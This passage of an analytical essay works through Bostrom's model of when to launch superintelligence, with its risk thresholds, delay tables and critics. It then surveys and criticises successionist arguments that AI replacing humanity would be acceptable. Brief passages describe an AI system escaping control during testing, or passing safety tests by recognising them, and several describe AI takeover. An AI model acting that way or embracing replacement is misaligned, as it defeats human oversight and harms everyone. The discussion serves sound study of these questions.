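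Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

At a 97% risk, the average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would otherwise have. Almost all of that average comes from the small chance of a very long life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

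The general formula allows life to become better as well as longer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one. If a death rate stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

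*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

| Quality of life after success | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking for 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Ana and Ben's one-in-ten risk is far below every limit in the table. Even if success meant only 60 years of ordinary life, launching would give them each 0.9 × 60 = 54 years on average instead of 40. So if Ben cares only about how long he can expect to live, and his only alternative is a permanent ban, he has good reason to take the gamble.

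### How long to wait

A permanent ban isn't the only alternative, because people could launch superintelligence later, when it might be safer. The drawback is that some people now alive would die while they waited. Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage every year. If the risk today is *p*<sub>0</sub> and *r* is the continuous rate at which it declines, the risk after *t* years is *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. A person's expected remaining years are then

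*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The first term counts the years she lives during the wait. The second multiplies her chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years she would then have. The delay that makes the total largest is

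*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

If this comes out negative, the model recommends launching at once.

The formula compares two ways a person could miss out on a much longer life, which are being killed by AI and dying before it is launched. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. But 1 in 40 people die during that year, and each would have had an even chance of the longer life, so their deaths reduce the average person's chance by 1.25 points, and waiting is better. At a risk of 10%, another year of research lowers the risk by only 1 point, while the deaths reduce the average chance by 2.25 points, so it is better to launch.

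| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

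*The best delay in Bostrom's basic timing model.*

The best delay is longest when safety research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, it soon makes AI safe enough to launch, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little reason to wait. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

The table doesn't include the risk that remains at the moment of launch. According to the formula, people should launch once that risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*), however high it was to begin with. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, so under the model people should launch even with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

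### What ten years would cost

The following example isn't in the paper, but it uses the same assumptions. Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk, so people can expect 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 more years on average. With a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, about 78% of them would survive a ten-year delay, and the average person would live for 8.8 of those ten years. If the risk has fallen to *p* by then, the delay pays when

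8.8 + 0.78 × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 700.

This requires a risk below about 37%. Safety research would have to cut the risk by just over 3% a year to make the delay worthwhile.

A death rate of 1 in 40 also makes a short delay look more harmful than it is. Among eight billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The model derives its rate from an average of forty remaining years and applies it to everybody, so a young child is as likely to die next year as a very old person. Most people alive today will die several decades from now. At the actual rate, about 92% would survive ten years, and the delay in the example would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 50% to below about 46%.

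Starting from Ana and Ben's 10% risk, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk below about 7.8% at the model's death rate, or below about 9.4% at the actual death rate. Using the actual rate makes less difference for delays of several decades, because today's population would grow old and die faster. War or engineered pandemics could also raise the death rate. But for a delay of a few years, the model overstates ordinary deaths about threefold, which biases it towards an early launch.

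### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

People may also care less about years in the distant future. With a discount rate of 3%, each year counts for 3% less than the one before. Bostrom's 1,400 years then count for about 33, and the 40 years for about 18. In the choice between now and never, the limit falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting usually favours a longer wait because it reduces the value of the 1,400 years much more than that of the 40.

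A better life after success has the opposite effect. If each year would be twice as good as a year now, the limit rises to about 72% and the best delays become shorter. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. But if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching at once when the risk is above about 34%, because waiting would still improve the chance of getting that life.

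Most people also value the tenth extra year more than the thousandth. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He models this by raising the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. The table adds these changes one at a time, assuming that research cuts the risk by 10% a year:

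| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Best delay at 20% risk | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | 72% | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, extra years lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

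*The delays are Bostrom's. All the limits below the first row are worked out from his formulas.*

The delays vary less across these assumptions than the limits do. At a risk of 50%, people should wait seven to eleven years on any of them, provided safety research makes steady progress. The power of 0.74 is less certain than it looks, because the studies behind it presumably covered lives of ordinary length, and people may value a fourteenth century of life much less than the curve implies.

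### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom therefore expects very fast progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and then little improvement for a long time.

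If he is right, a month of waiting adds the most safety just after the capability arrives, and the best pause then is often several months or a few years. It can even make sense to speed up the earlier research to reach this period sooner. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, superintelligence would be available in five years by default, but the best launch time in his model is after only 1.3 years.

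This advice depends on the burst, which is an assumption of the model rather than a prediction. The model also treats launch as the only dangerous moment. A system capable of escaping its developers' control might do so during testing, in which case pausing after it was built would be less safe than pausing before. Speeding up the earlier research would also leave less time to prepare for this.

Bostrom models how safety tests could inform the decision to launch. At first, the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. A system's chance of passing a test is 100% minus its risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. If we ignore any safety work done in the meantime, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is therefore to let the test results determine when to launch, rather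 than fix a date in advance. This works only if each test provides new information. A system that recognised tests and behaved well in all of them could pass ten in a row, but the last nine passes would add no evidence that it was safe.

A pause could also backfire. People might lose patience with one that came too early. Research might move to secret military projects or to less cautious countries. Computers would keep improving, so AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says current leads are a few months at most, and many of the optimal pauses in his models are longer. Those would need rivals or governments to cooperate, which brings back the dangers he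 wants to avoid.

### The great-grandmother and the child

A delay harms some people much more than others. A six-year-old girl will almost certainly survive a ten-year delay, but her dying great-grandmother won't. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from the gamble and often can't wait for better odds. Many public policies give extra weight to people who are badly off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this is a reason to launch sooner.

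In judging who is worse off, Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the length of people's whole lives than how much they have lived so far. He gives the example of a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who both have a disease that will kill them at thirty. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to fifty. The ten-year-old has had less life so far but doesn't seem to have the stronger claim, since both would die at the same age without the medicine.

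The "full cup" view, as Bostrom calls it, is the hardest to reconcile with launching superintelligence early. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer isn't significantly better. Superintelligence then has less to offer, and a failed launch would deprive the young of most of the life that counts, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom replies that extra years look unappealing today because old age often brings pain, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but not of how much they would value living for centuries.

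Priority for the worst off can also count against an early launch. If AI killed a six-year-old, she would have had one of the shortest lives of anyone. Bostrom judges how badly off people are by how they would fare without superintelligence, so he gives the child no extra weight for the harm a failed launch would do to her. Someone who ranked people by how their lives actually turned out would be more cautious about launching early.

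### Killing 97% to save 3%

One reader of the paper objected to its arithmetic. Suppose a government could give 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97% today. If it chose the victims at random, everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, just as it would in a launch with a 97% risk of extinction. The simple model scores the two cases equally, even though almost everyone would find the government's plan monstrous.

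The reader added that the launch is worse than the government's plan if future generations matter even slightly. The plan leaves 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, while the launch has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. So anyone who finds the plan monstrous should object to the launch at least as strongly. Even a launch with a 19% risk, which can be optimal under the timing model, has the same expected death toll as killing about 1.5 billion people to give everyone else longer lives.

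Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models add some of the missing considerations. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological development to continue. A lottery that gives everyone equal chances still produces very unequal outcomes, and many people think that inequality matters.

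The first reply is correct, but accepting it means accepting that a rise in life expectancy can't settle whether to launch. The second is weaker, because launching a system that you expect to kill people is more than letting events take their course. The appeal to equality identifies a difference between the cases, but it is hard to believe that the launch becomes acceptable because its failure would leave no survivors to be better off than the dead. The objection shows that it can be wrong to impose a gamble on people even when it is a good bet for all of them. It doesn't show that this gamble is a bad bet for each person who takes it.

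### Longer lives without superintelligence

Other readers objected to comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. They argued that medical research will continue without superintelligence, that narrower AI systems could help with it, and that people could try to preserve the brains of the dying in the hope of reviving them later. The timing models allow a later launch, which meets part of this objection. Bostrom also says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait fifty years, because most of us would still be alive. He thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if superintelligence is decades away.

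Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence, although the limit depends heavily on this. Suppose that without superintelligence a person has a one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 more years and otherwise has 40. Her life expectancy without the launch is then 176 more years, and the limit falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is one in two, the limit is 49%. Bostrom has replied that progress against ageing has been slow, and that hardly anyone signs up to have their body or brain preserved. Those are reasonable grounds for using a low probability, but he never includes one in his main results.

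### If success brings less than promised

The model also assumes that if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, its medical benefits will reach everyone. Politics or money might keep them from most people, or biology might be harder than Bostrom expects. If a survivor has only a one-in-ten chance of getting 1,400 years and otherwise gets the usual 40, the highest risk worth taking is 77%. If the chance is one in a hundred, the limit falls to 25%.

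Some futures could be worse than death. If a small group used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else forever, people might live for centuries in servitude. The simple model would count those centuries as a benefit unless someone assigned them a negative quality. Bostrom points out that the model also leaves out the possibility that a misaligned superintelligence would not kill everyone. People could therefore rationally accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction, but only if the survivors would be glad to be alive.

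AI might also make people much richer without making their lives much longer. Bostrom describes a 2024 model by Jones, the economist who worked out how much to spend on AI safety. In it, a planner chooses how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The total risk therefore grows the longer the AI runs, whereas in Bostrom's own models the risk comes all at once. Jones found that the planner's choice depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that the planner will accept a much greater total risk if AI also reduces mortality.

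A one-off gamble with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's consumption is worth 5 units, and AI either kills everyone or raises everyone's consumption a hundredfold. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. If a year is worth 5 + ln *c*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, and a hundredfold increase makes a year worth 9.6 units. If a year is instead worth 6 − 1/*c*, no increase in consumption can make it worth more than 6.

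| How extra consumption loses value | Highest risk worth taking if lives stay the same length | If lives also become twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly: 5 + ln *c* | 48% | 74% |
| Quickly: 6 − 1/*c* | 17% | 58% |

In the bottom row, people who are already comfortable have little use for a hundred times as much money, so they shouldn't risk much for it. A longer life still appeals to them because they would have more years to enjoy what they have. So the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on the medical benefits than on the economic ones, and the medical benefits are harder to predict.

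### Children and later generations

The calculations so far treat each person as if they cared only about their own life. Bostrom grants that an old woman might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren. But her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

They cancel out only among people who are already alive. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and no one in the future has an opposing wish for us to hurry. Bostrom thinks this concern belongs in the impersonal analysis that he postponed. His critics object that existing people have this concern, so a study of what is good for them should include it. Bostrom has answered that in practice voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues partly fit both claims,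 since Americans gave preventing extinction a high priority only when it did not compete with other goals.

Even a modest concern for later generations could change the best launch date considerably. Suppose the risk from launching now is 50% and falls by 10% a year. In the basic timing model, the best delay for people who care only about themselves is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to 19%. They can then expect to live about 910 more years on average. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone who might come after them, they could wait almost 20 years. The risk would then be about 6%, roughly a third as great, and they could still expect about 819 more years.

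### Haggstrom's charge

Haggstrom thinks that Bostrom has chosen the wrong thing to study. He complains that the restriction to people now alive, though openly stated in the paper's title, works as a "deniability clause". Bostrom can publish arguments for rushing ahead, and when someone calls them reckless, he can say that he was only exploring one perspective. Haggstrom insists that researchers are responsible for what they publish now and what they leave for later, especially if they believe they may not get the chance to publish the rest.

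He also objects that the paper measures how well people's lives would go and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that an average person, if asked what chance of extinction in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to a thousand, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. Someone could answer that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought clearly. Haggstrom isn't against all paternalism, but he opposes pursuing very long lives for people when doing so has a 95% chance of killing them. He has no survey to support his guess about the average person, but Bostrom's figures can't refute it, because they measure what would lengthen people's lives rather than what people would choose. Haggstrom adds that the paper never mentions consent, and he dreads policymakers using it as a guide.

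At least one influential reader took the paper as advice. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in the newsletter *Import AI 445* under a heading that said superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". The summary below mentioned that a pause might make sense near the end. The heading did not mention that the paper's conclusion depends on leaving out future generations.

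Bostrom has defended the paper as one part of a larger inquiry. He claims only that the person-affecting view may be part of the truth about ethics, and his earlier papers explored the impersonal view. That is a fair defence of the research, but a less convincing one of its presentation, because the paper's opening comparison is much easier to remember than the restriction on it. The first sentence of the abstract says that superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, and the restriction to people now alive comes only in the next sentence.

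## Whether it would matter if AI replaced the human species

Bostrom's calculation covered only people now alive. Including future people usually makes extinction look far worse, because it is assumed that nobody would come after us. That assumption would be false if AI systems killed us and then filled the galaxy with happy digital minds. Some successionists conclude that replacement by AI would be acceptable, and others that it would be an improvement. They differ from pro-extinctionists like Benatar, who prefers a world with nobody in it.

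### The argument from welfare

The simplest case for replacement has two premises:

1. What matters is how well lives go, whoever lives them.
2. AI systems could have better lives than humans, or more of them.
3. So a future of AI systems without humans could be as good as a human future, or better.

The conclusion is only about what could happen. Derek Shiller (2017) argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should make it happen. He assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds every trait that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to love, and leave out our worst traits. Evolution gave us ageing, cruelty and desires we can never satisfy because it favoured survival over happiness, and a designer wouldn't have to do the same.

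Shiller then relies on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, according to which we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even if different individuals will then exist. He defends it by starting from most people's belief that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. Those later people will owe their existence to our choices, as in Parfit's non-identity problem, so we can't say that pollution made any of them worse off. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a future where people fare worse, which means we also have a reason to choose one where they fare better. Shiller concludes that once artificial creatures could live much better than humans on the same land and energy, we should let our species die out and leave the resources to them.

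He rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but allows that we might do nothing wrong by carrying on as we are.

Shiller also answers several objections. If hardship gives life meaning, designers could include the right amount, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. Even if medicine could make humans happier, designing a good life from scratch would probably still be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be easily repaired. If the world needs variety, artificial creatures could vary more than we do, and we could keep a token number of people in small communities.

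That last concession undermines the case for extinction, because if some humans can stay, the dispute is about how many, and that depends on the resources they use. Shiller considers a single planet, where humans take up farmland that artificial creatures wouldn't need. But the enormous futures in this debate involve other stars, and Bostrom's 2003 estimate assumed 10<sup>13</sup> of them. If humans kept the Sun and AI systems took the rest, the AI systems would give up one ten-trillionth of the total.

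The principle also applies only when we would sacrifice little. Even painless extinction would be a great loss to someone who badly wants grandchildren, or who wants humanity to continue. Shiller regards our attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring our own race, but people can be hurt by losing something even if they can't justify their attachment to it.

He accepts that some readers will treat the argument as a *reductio*, in which an absurd conclusion shows that an assumption must be false. Those readers then have to say which assumption they reject. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could recognise them. They could also find something valuable in us that nobody can copy, or hold that we owe future generations very little.

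### An asteroid compared with an AI takeover

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, uses the first premise for a more limited purpose. Longtermists often argue for delaying AI because extinction would waste an astronomical amount of future value. Barnett replies that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation, whereas AI systems that took over could settle the galaxy themselves. He suspects that people who ignore this difference care about the human species as a category, which an impartial utilitarian has no reason to do.

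He calls the death of every human being a devastating tragedy and says he doesn't want AI to replace him or anyone else by force. He thinks the tragedy would consist mainly of eight billion deaths, which would be terrible but not astronomically bad.

We can check this with Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people. If the AI systems' future is worth a fraction *f* of the human future it replaces, the long-term loss, measured in lives, is (1 − *f*) × 500 trillion.

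| Value of the AI future compared with ours | Long-term loss | Compared with killing 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 trillion lives | 62,500 times as large |
| Half | 250 trillion lives | 31,250 times as large |
| 99% | 5 trillion lives | 625 times as large |
| 99.998% | 10 billion lives | About the same |
| 120% | None; a gain of 100 trillion | The gain is 12,500 times as large |

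So Barnett is right that an AI takeover needn't be as bad as an asteroid, but the long-term loss is still astronomical unless the AI future would be almost exactly as good as ours, or better. He has replied to critics that an AI civilisation could be much worse than ours or much better, and that without evidence we shouldn't assume it would be worse. If the two possibilities balanced, the average value of an AI future could be close to 100% of the value of ours.

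The bottom row is a problem for him too. A utilitarian who expected AI systems to do 20% better than us should want them to take over even if they killed everyone. One critic took this as a good reason to reject classical utilitarianism. Anyone who rejects the takeover because it would kill everyone accepts that something besides total welfare counts, such as people's right not to be killed. They then can't dismiss loyalty to humanity just because it isn't utilitarian.

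Barnett also compares an AI takeover to the way each generation dies and the next one runs the world. But most parents want to have children and hope their children will outlive them, and children don't usually kill their parents to take their property.

### Mind children and worthy successors

Other successionists, rather than adding up welfare, argue that what matters is something other than our species, and that AI systems could inherit it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton says that we guide and teach our children without trying to control them for ever, and that AI will be no different. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes both as examples of the idea that AI systems are our children.

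Parents can let go of a child because it has a human brain and grows up among people, so it will almost certainly come to love some of them and feel guilty about hurting them. Nobody knows how to guarantee this in an AI system. Sutton's advice makes sense for a machine that has turned out well, but he would need a reason beyond the comparison with children to expect AI systems to turn out well.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015. The word normally refers to treating animals' interests as less important because of their species, by analogy with racism. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled that at Musk's birthday party Page described digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This is one guest's memory of an argument, and Page may have put it more carefully.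 As Tegmark reports it, the phrase combines the claim that this step is natural with the claim that it is desirable. The first doesn't establish the second, since smallpox was also natural and we were right to get rid of it.

Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, makes a similar leap. He claims that physics favours futures in which matter captures and uses more energy, and that we should help this process along. He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But even if he is right about the physics, it doesn't follow that we should support this process.

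The AI market researcher Daniel Faggella has organised meetings about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI system so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it.

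Faggella's guests wanted different things. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it was all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

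Vox calls the view highly influential, but people can attend a symposium without agreeing with its organiser, and Vox could quote only the keynote speakers by name. The article is good evidence that people inside leading laboratories take succession seriously, but it doesn't show how many people support it.

### Accepting, welcoming and forcing replacement

Musk has been more ambiguous than Page. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this to mean that machines should replace us. But Musk could be proud of what comes after humanity without wanting humanity to end.

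People who accept replacement may think that it wouldn't make the future worthless, or may simply see no way to prevent it. Barnett accepts it in the first sense. He thinks an AI civilisation could be valuable, though he doesn't want one to displace us by force. A laboratory employee quoted in Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) sounds closer to the second, though he was resigned to disempowerment rather than extinction. He expected a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was better than everyone dying.

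Others in the industry reject that resignation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* discusses the accusation that AI developers quietly plan to let AI systems take control. The AI researcher Jan Leike denies that there is a consensus for doing so, and Boaz Barak argues that people should keep control. Mowshowitz thinks no laboratory has a workable alternative to handing over control, other than not building superintelligence.

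Shiller and Faggella welcome replacement, at least by the right successor. Shiller explicitly rejects using force to bring it about. But without force, replacement is very unlikely to end in extinction. If 99% of people chose to have artificial children, the remaining 1% would still be 80 million people, who could have children and grandchildren of their own. Our species would die out only if almost everybody agreed, generation after generation. A successionist must therefore either accept a world that humans and AI systems share or override the people who refuse. Kulveit thinks that force and trickery are the main ways succession could happen, because most people want their children to inherit the future.

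Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the label hides a related ambition. Many people in Silicon Valley want to become digital beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds, rather than have newly built AI systems displace us. Some of them expect ordinary humans to live alongside these posthumans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this implausible, because we would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted.

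Whether AIs would get rid of us depends on what they cared about. Retired people also use resources and produce little, but their families are usually glad to have them. On the other hand, hardly anyone hates gorillas, and they have still lost most of their forests to us. So Torres is right that coexistence wouldn't happen automatically, but wrong that it is hopeless.

People can also want artificial heirs without wanting humanity to die out. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our own. This resembles Scheffler's point that the meaning of much of what we do depends on people coming after us. Danaher's argument supports creating artificial offspring but gives no reason to replace humans with them.

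### Taking humanity's side

Many people would refuse to be replaced even if Shiller were right about how well his artificial creatures would live. They face the hard question of why loyalty to our species is any better than loyalty to our race. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" in their arguments with "North American values" to see whether the arguments then seem to favour an arbitrary group.

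Bernard Williams gave a well-known defence of loyalty to our own species in "The Human Prejudice". He agreed that humans aren't important from a cosmic point of view, but argued that no one else is either, so our loyalty doesn't conflict with any cosmic ranking. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after fair consideration, that the world would be better without us. Williams thought it would be natural to ask a human who sided with them "Which side are you on?", and that such a person would have misunderstood the situation.

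But a racist can ask the same thing. Williams replied that racists rarely treat skin colour by itself as a reason. They usually claim, falsely, that the other race is stupid or dangerous, whereas people openly say that they helped someone because he was a human being. This is a real difference, but it doesn't cover the racist who admits that he just prefers his own people. The alien case differs more clearly from racism because the humans are defending themselves. Any ethnic group under threat of removal may take its own side, and nobody would call that racism. So Williams's argument supports resisting replacement, but not enslaving a conscious AI system that threatens nobody.

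The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose a museum could scrape the paint off a good picture and use the canvas for a slightly better one. Someone who loved the picture would refuse, even though the change would increase the total amount of beauty, because loving a thing means more than valuing how much beauty it contains. In the same way, we can value human beings and their way of life for more than the amount of welfare they contain, so we need not agree to replace them with beings who would have more.

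Cohen's principle is not very vulnerable to the charge of racism, because it protects every valuable thing that exists, including other peoples and their cultures, and so gives no support to driving them out. A man might still invoke it to keep his town white, but he would have to show that whiteness itself was valuable, apart from the people and customs he was fond of. Cohen also thought that a large enough improvement could sometimes justify a loss, so the principle is a weaker defence of humanity if AI systems would live a thousand times better than we do. If valuable AI beings ever exist, the principle will also count against our destroying them.

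The AI researcher Nina Panickssery compares loyalty to humanity with loyalty to her family. She prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and she wouldn't have her family killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't claim that humans are objectively best, and she would accept very gradual change in the species if each generation endorsed the next. But she objects to a successor that takes over from outside, as if chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat and the llamas had grown clever, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and inherited the planet.

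She says that biology hardwired this preference into her. One reader answered that biology had also given him an urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. He is right that an instinct doesn't justify itself. Racists also sometimes describe their race as an extended family.

But even love of one's real family has limits. A mother may save for her own son's education, but she may not steal from the boy next door to pay for it. Segregation laws were like that theft, because they took votes, schools and homes from people who had a right to them. Deciding not to build our replacements takes nothing from anyone, because the replacements don't exist. A state that discouraged one ethnic group from having children would still be racist, but the people it wronged would be the adults who wanted those children, and so far there is no comparable group of AI parents.

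This seems to be the best answer to the charge of speciesism, but if AI systems that never exist lose nothing, then neither do human beings who never exist. Someone who gives this answer therefore can't also rely on Sagan's 500 trillion future people. They can still appeal to the eight billion people alive today, most of whom presumably want humanity to go on. They would also have to reconsider their answer once conscious AI systems existed, because such systems would have interests of their own.

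### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit argues that successionism appeals to people because it relieves discomfort. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or dread being on the losing side of history. Successionism eases all of these feelings by letting people see the catastrophe as progress and those who build the AI as heroes.

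He thinks the view draws on ideas that were already popular. Disgust at human cruelty makes our extinction seem less sad. The history of civil rights makes it easy to call defending humanity bigotry. Stories about the inevitable march of progress make resistance seem pointless. People try out combinations of such ideas, and the ones that relieve the most tension spread, whether or not they are true.

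Kulveit's explanation of why people believe in successionism doesn't refute it. An insurance salesman may believe in insurance because it makes him feel better about his job, but whether his customers need it depends on the cost of the policy and the chance of a fire. Kulveit says he isn't examining whether successionism is true, although he believes it is false and dangerous. One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about why people believe in AI risk. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of ideas about doom.

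His explanation does affect how much a belief's popularity counts as evidence for it. If AI developers would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is poor evidence for it. The same applies to fears of extinction in any group where people gain respect by being pessimistic.

### Whether AI systems would be conscious

According to the welfare argument, machines that feel nothing have no more value than rocks, however intelligent they are. The second premise therefore requires conscious AI systems, and nobody has shown that these are possible. Seth's doubts about whether digital systems could be conscious are a reason to hesitate over the premise, as is scientists' disagreement about what consciousness is in humans.

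Two leading theories of consciousness disagree about whether machines could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other processes, and software could perhaps do something similar. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely a system's physical parts affect one another, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. In 2025 the Cogitate collaboration published a test of predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on beforehand. It measured brain activity in 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of each theory.

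Experiments on AI systems also haven't settled whether they feel anything. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into the activity of language models and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that some models have a limited, unreliable ability to report on their internal states. A thermostat with a display can also report its internal state, so this ability doesn't show that a model feels anything.

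AI systems' statements about themselves are even weaker evidence. Kulveit points out that developers often train or instruct them to deny being conscious, while people on less supervised platforms tend to reward the ones that claim it, so the answers reflect what developers or users want to hear. Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. But nobody knows whether brain waves are essential or just one way of producing consciousness.

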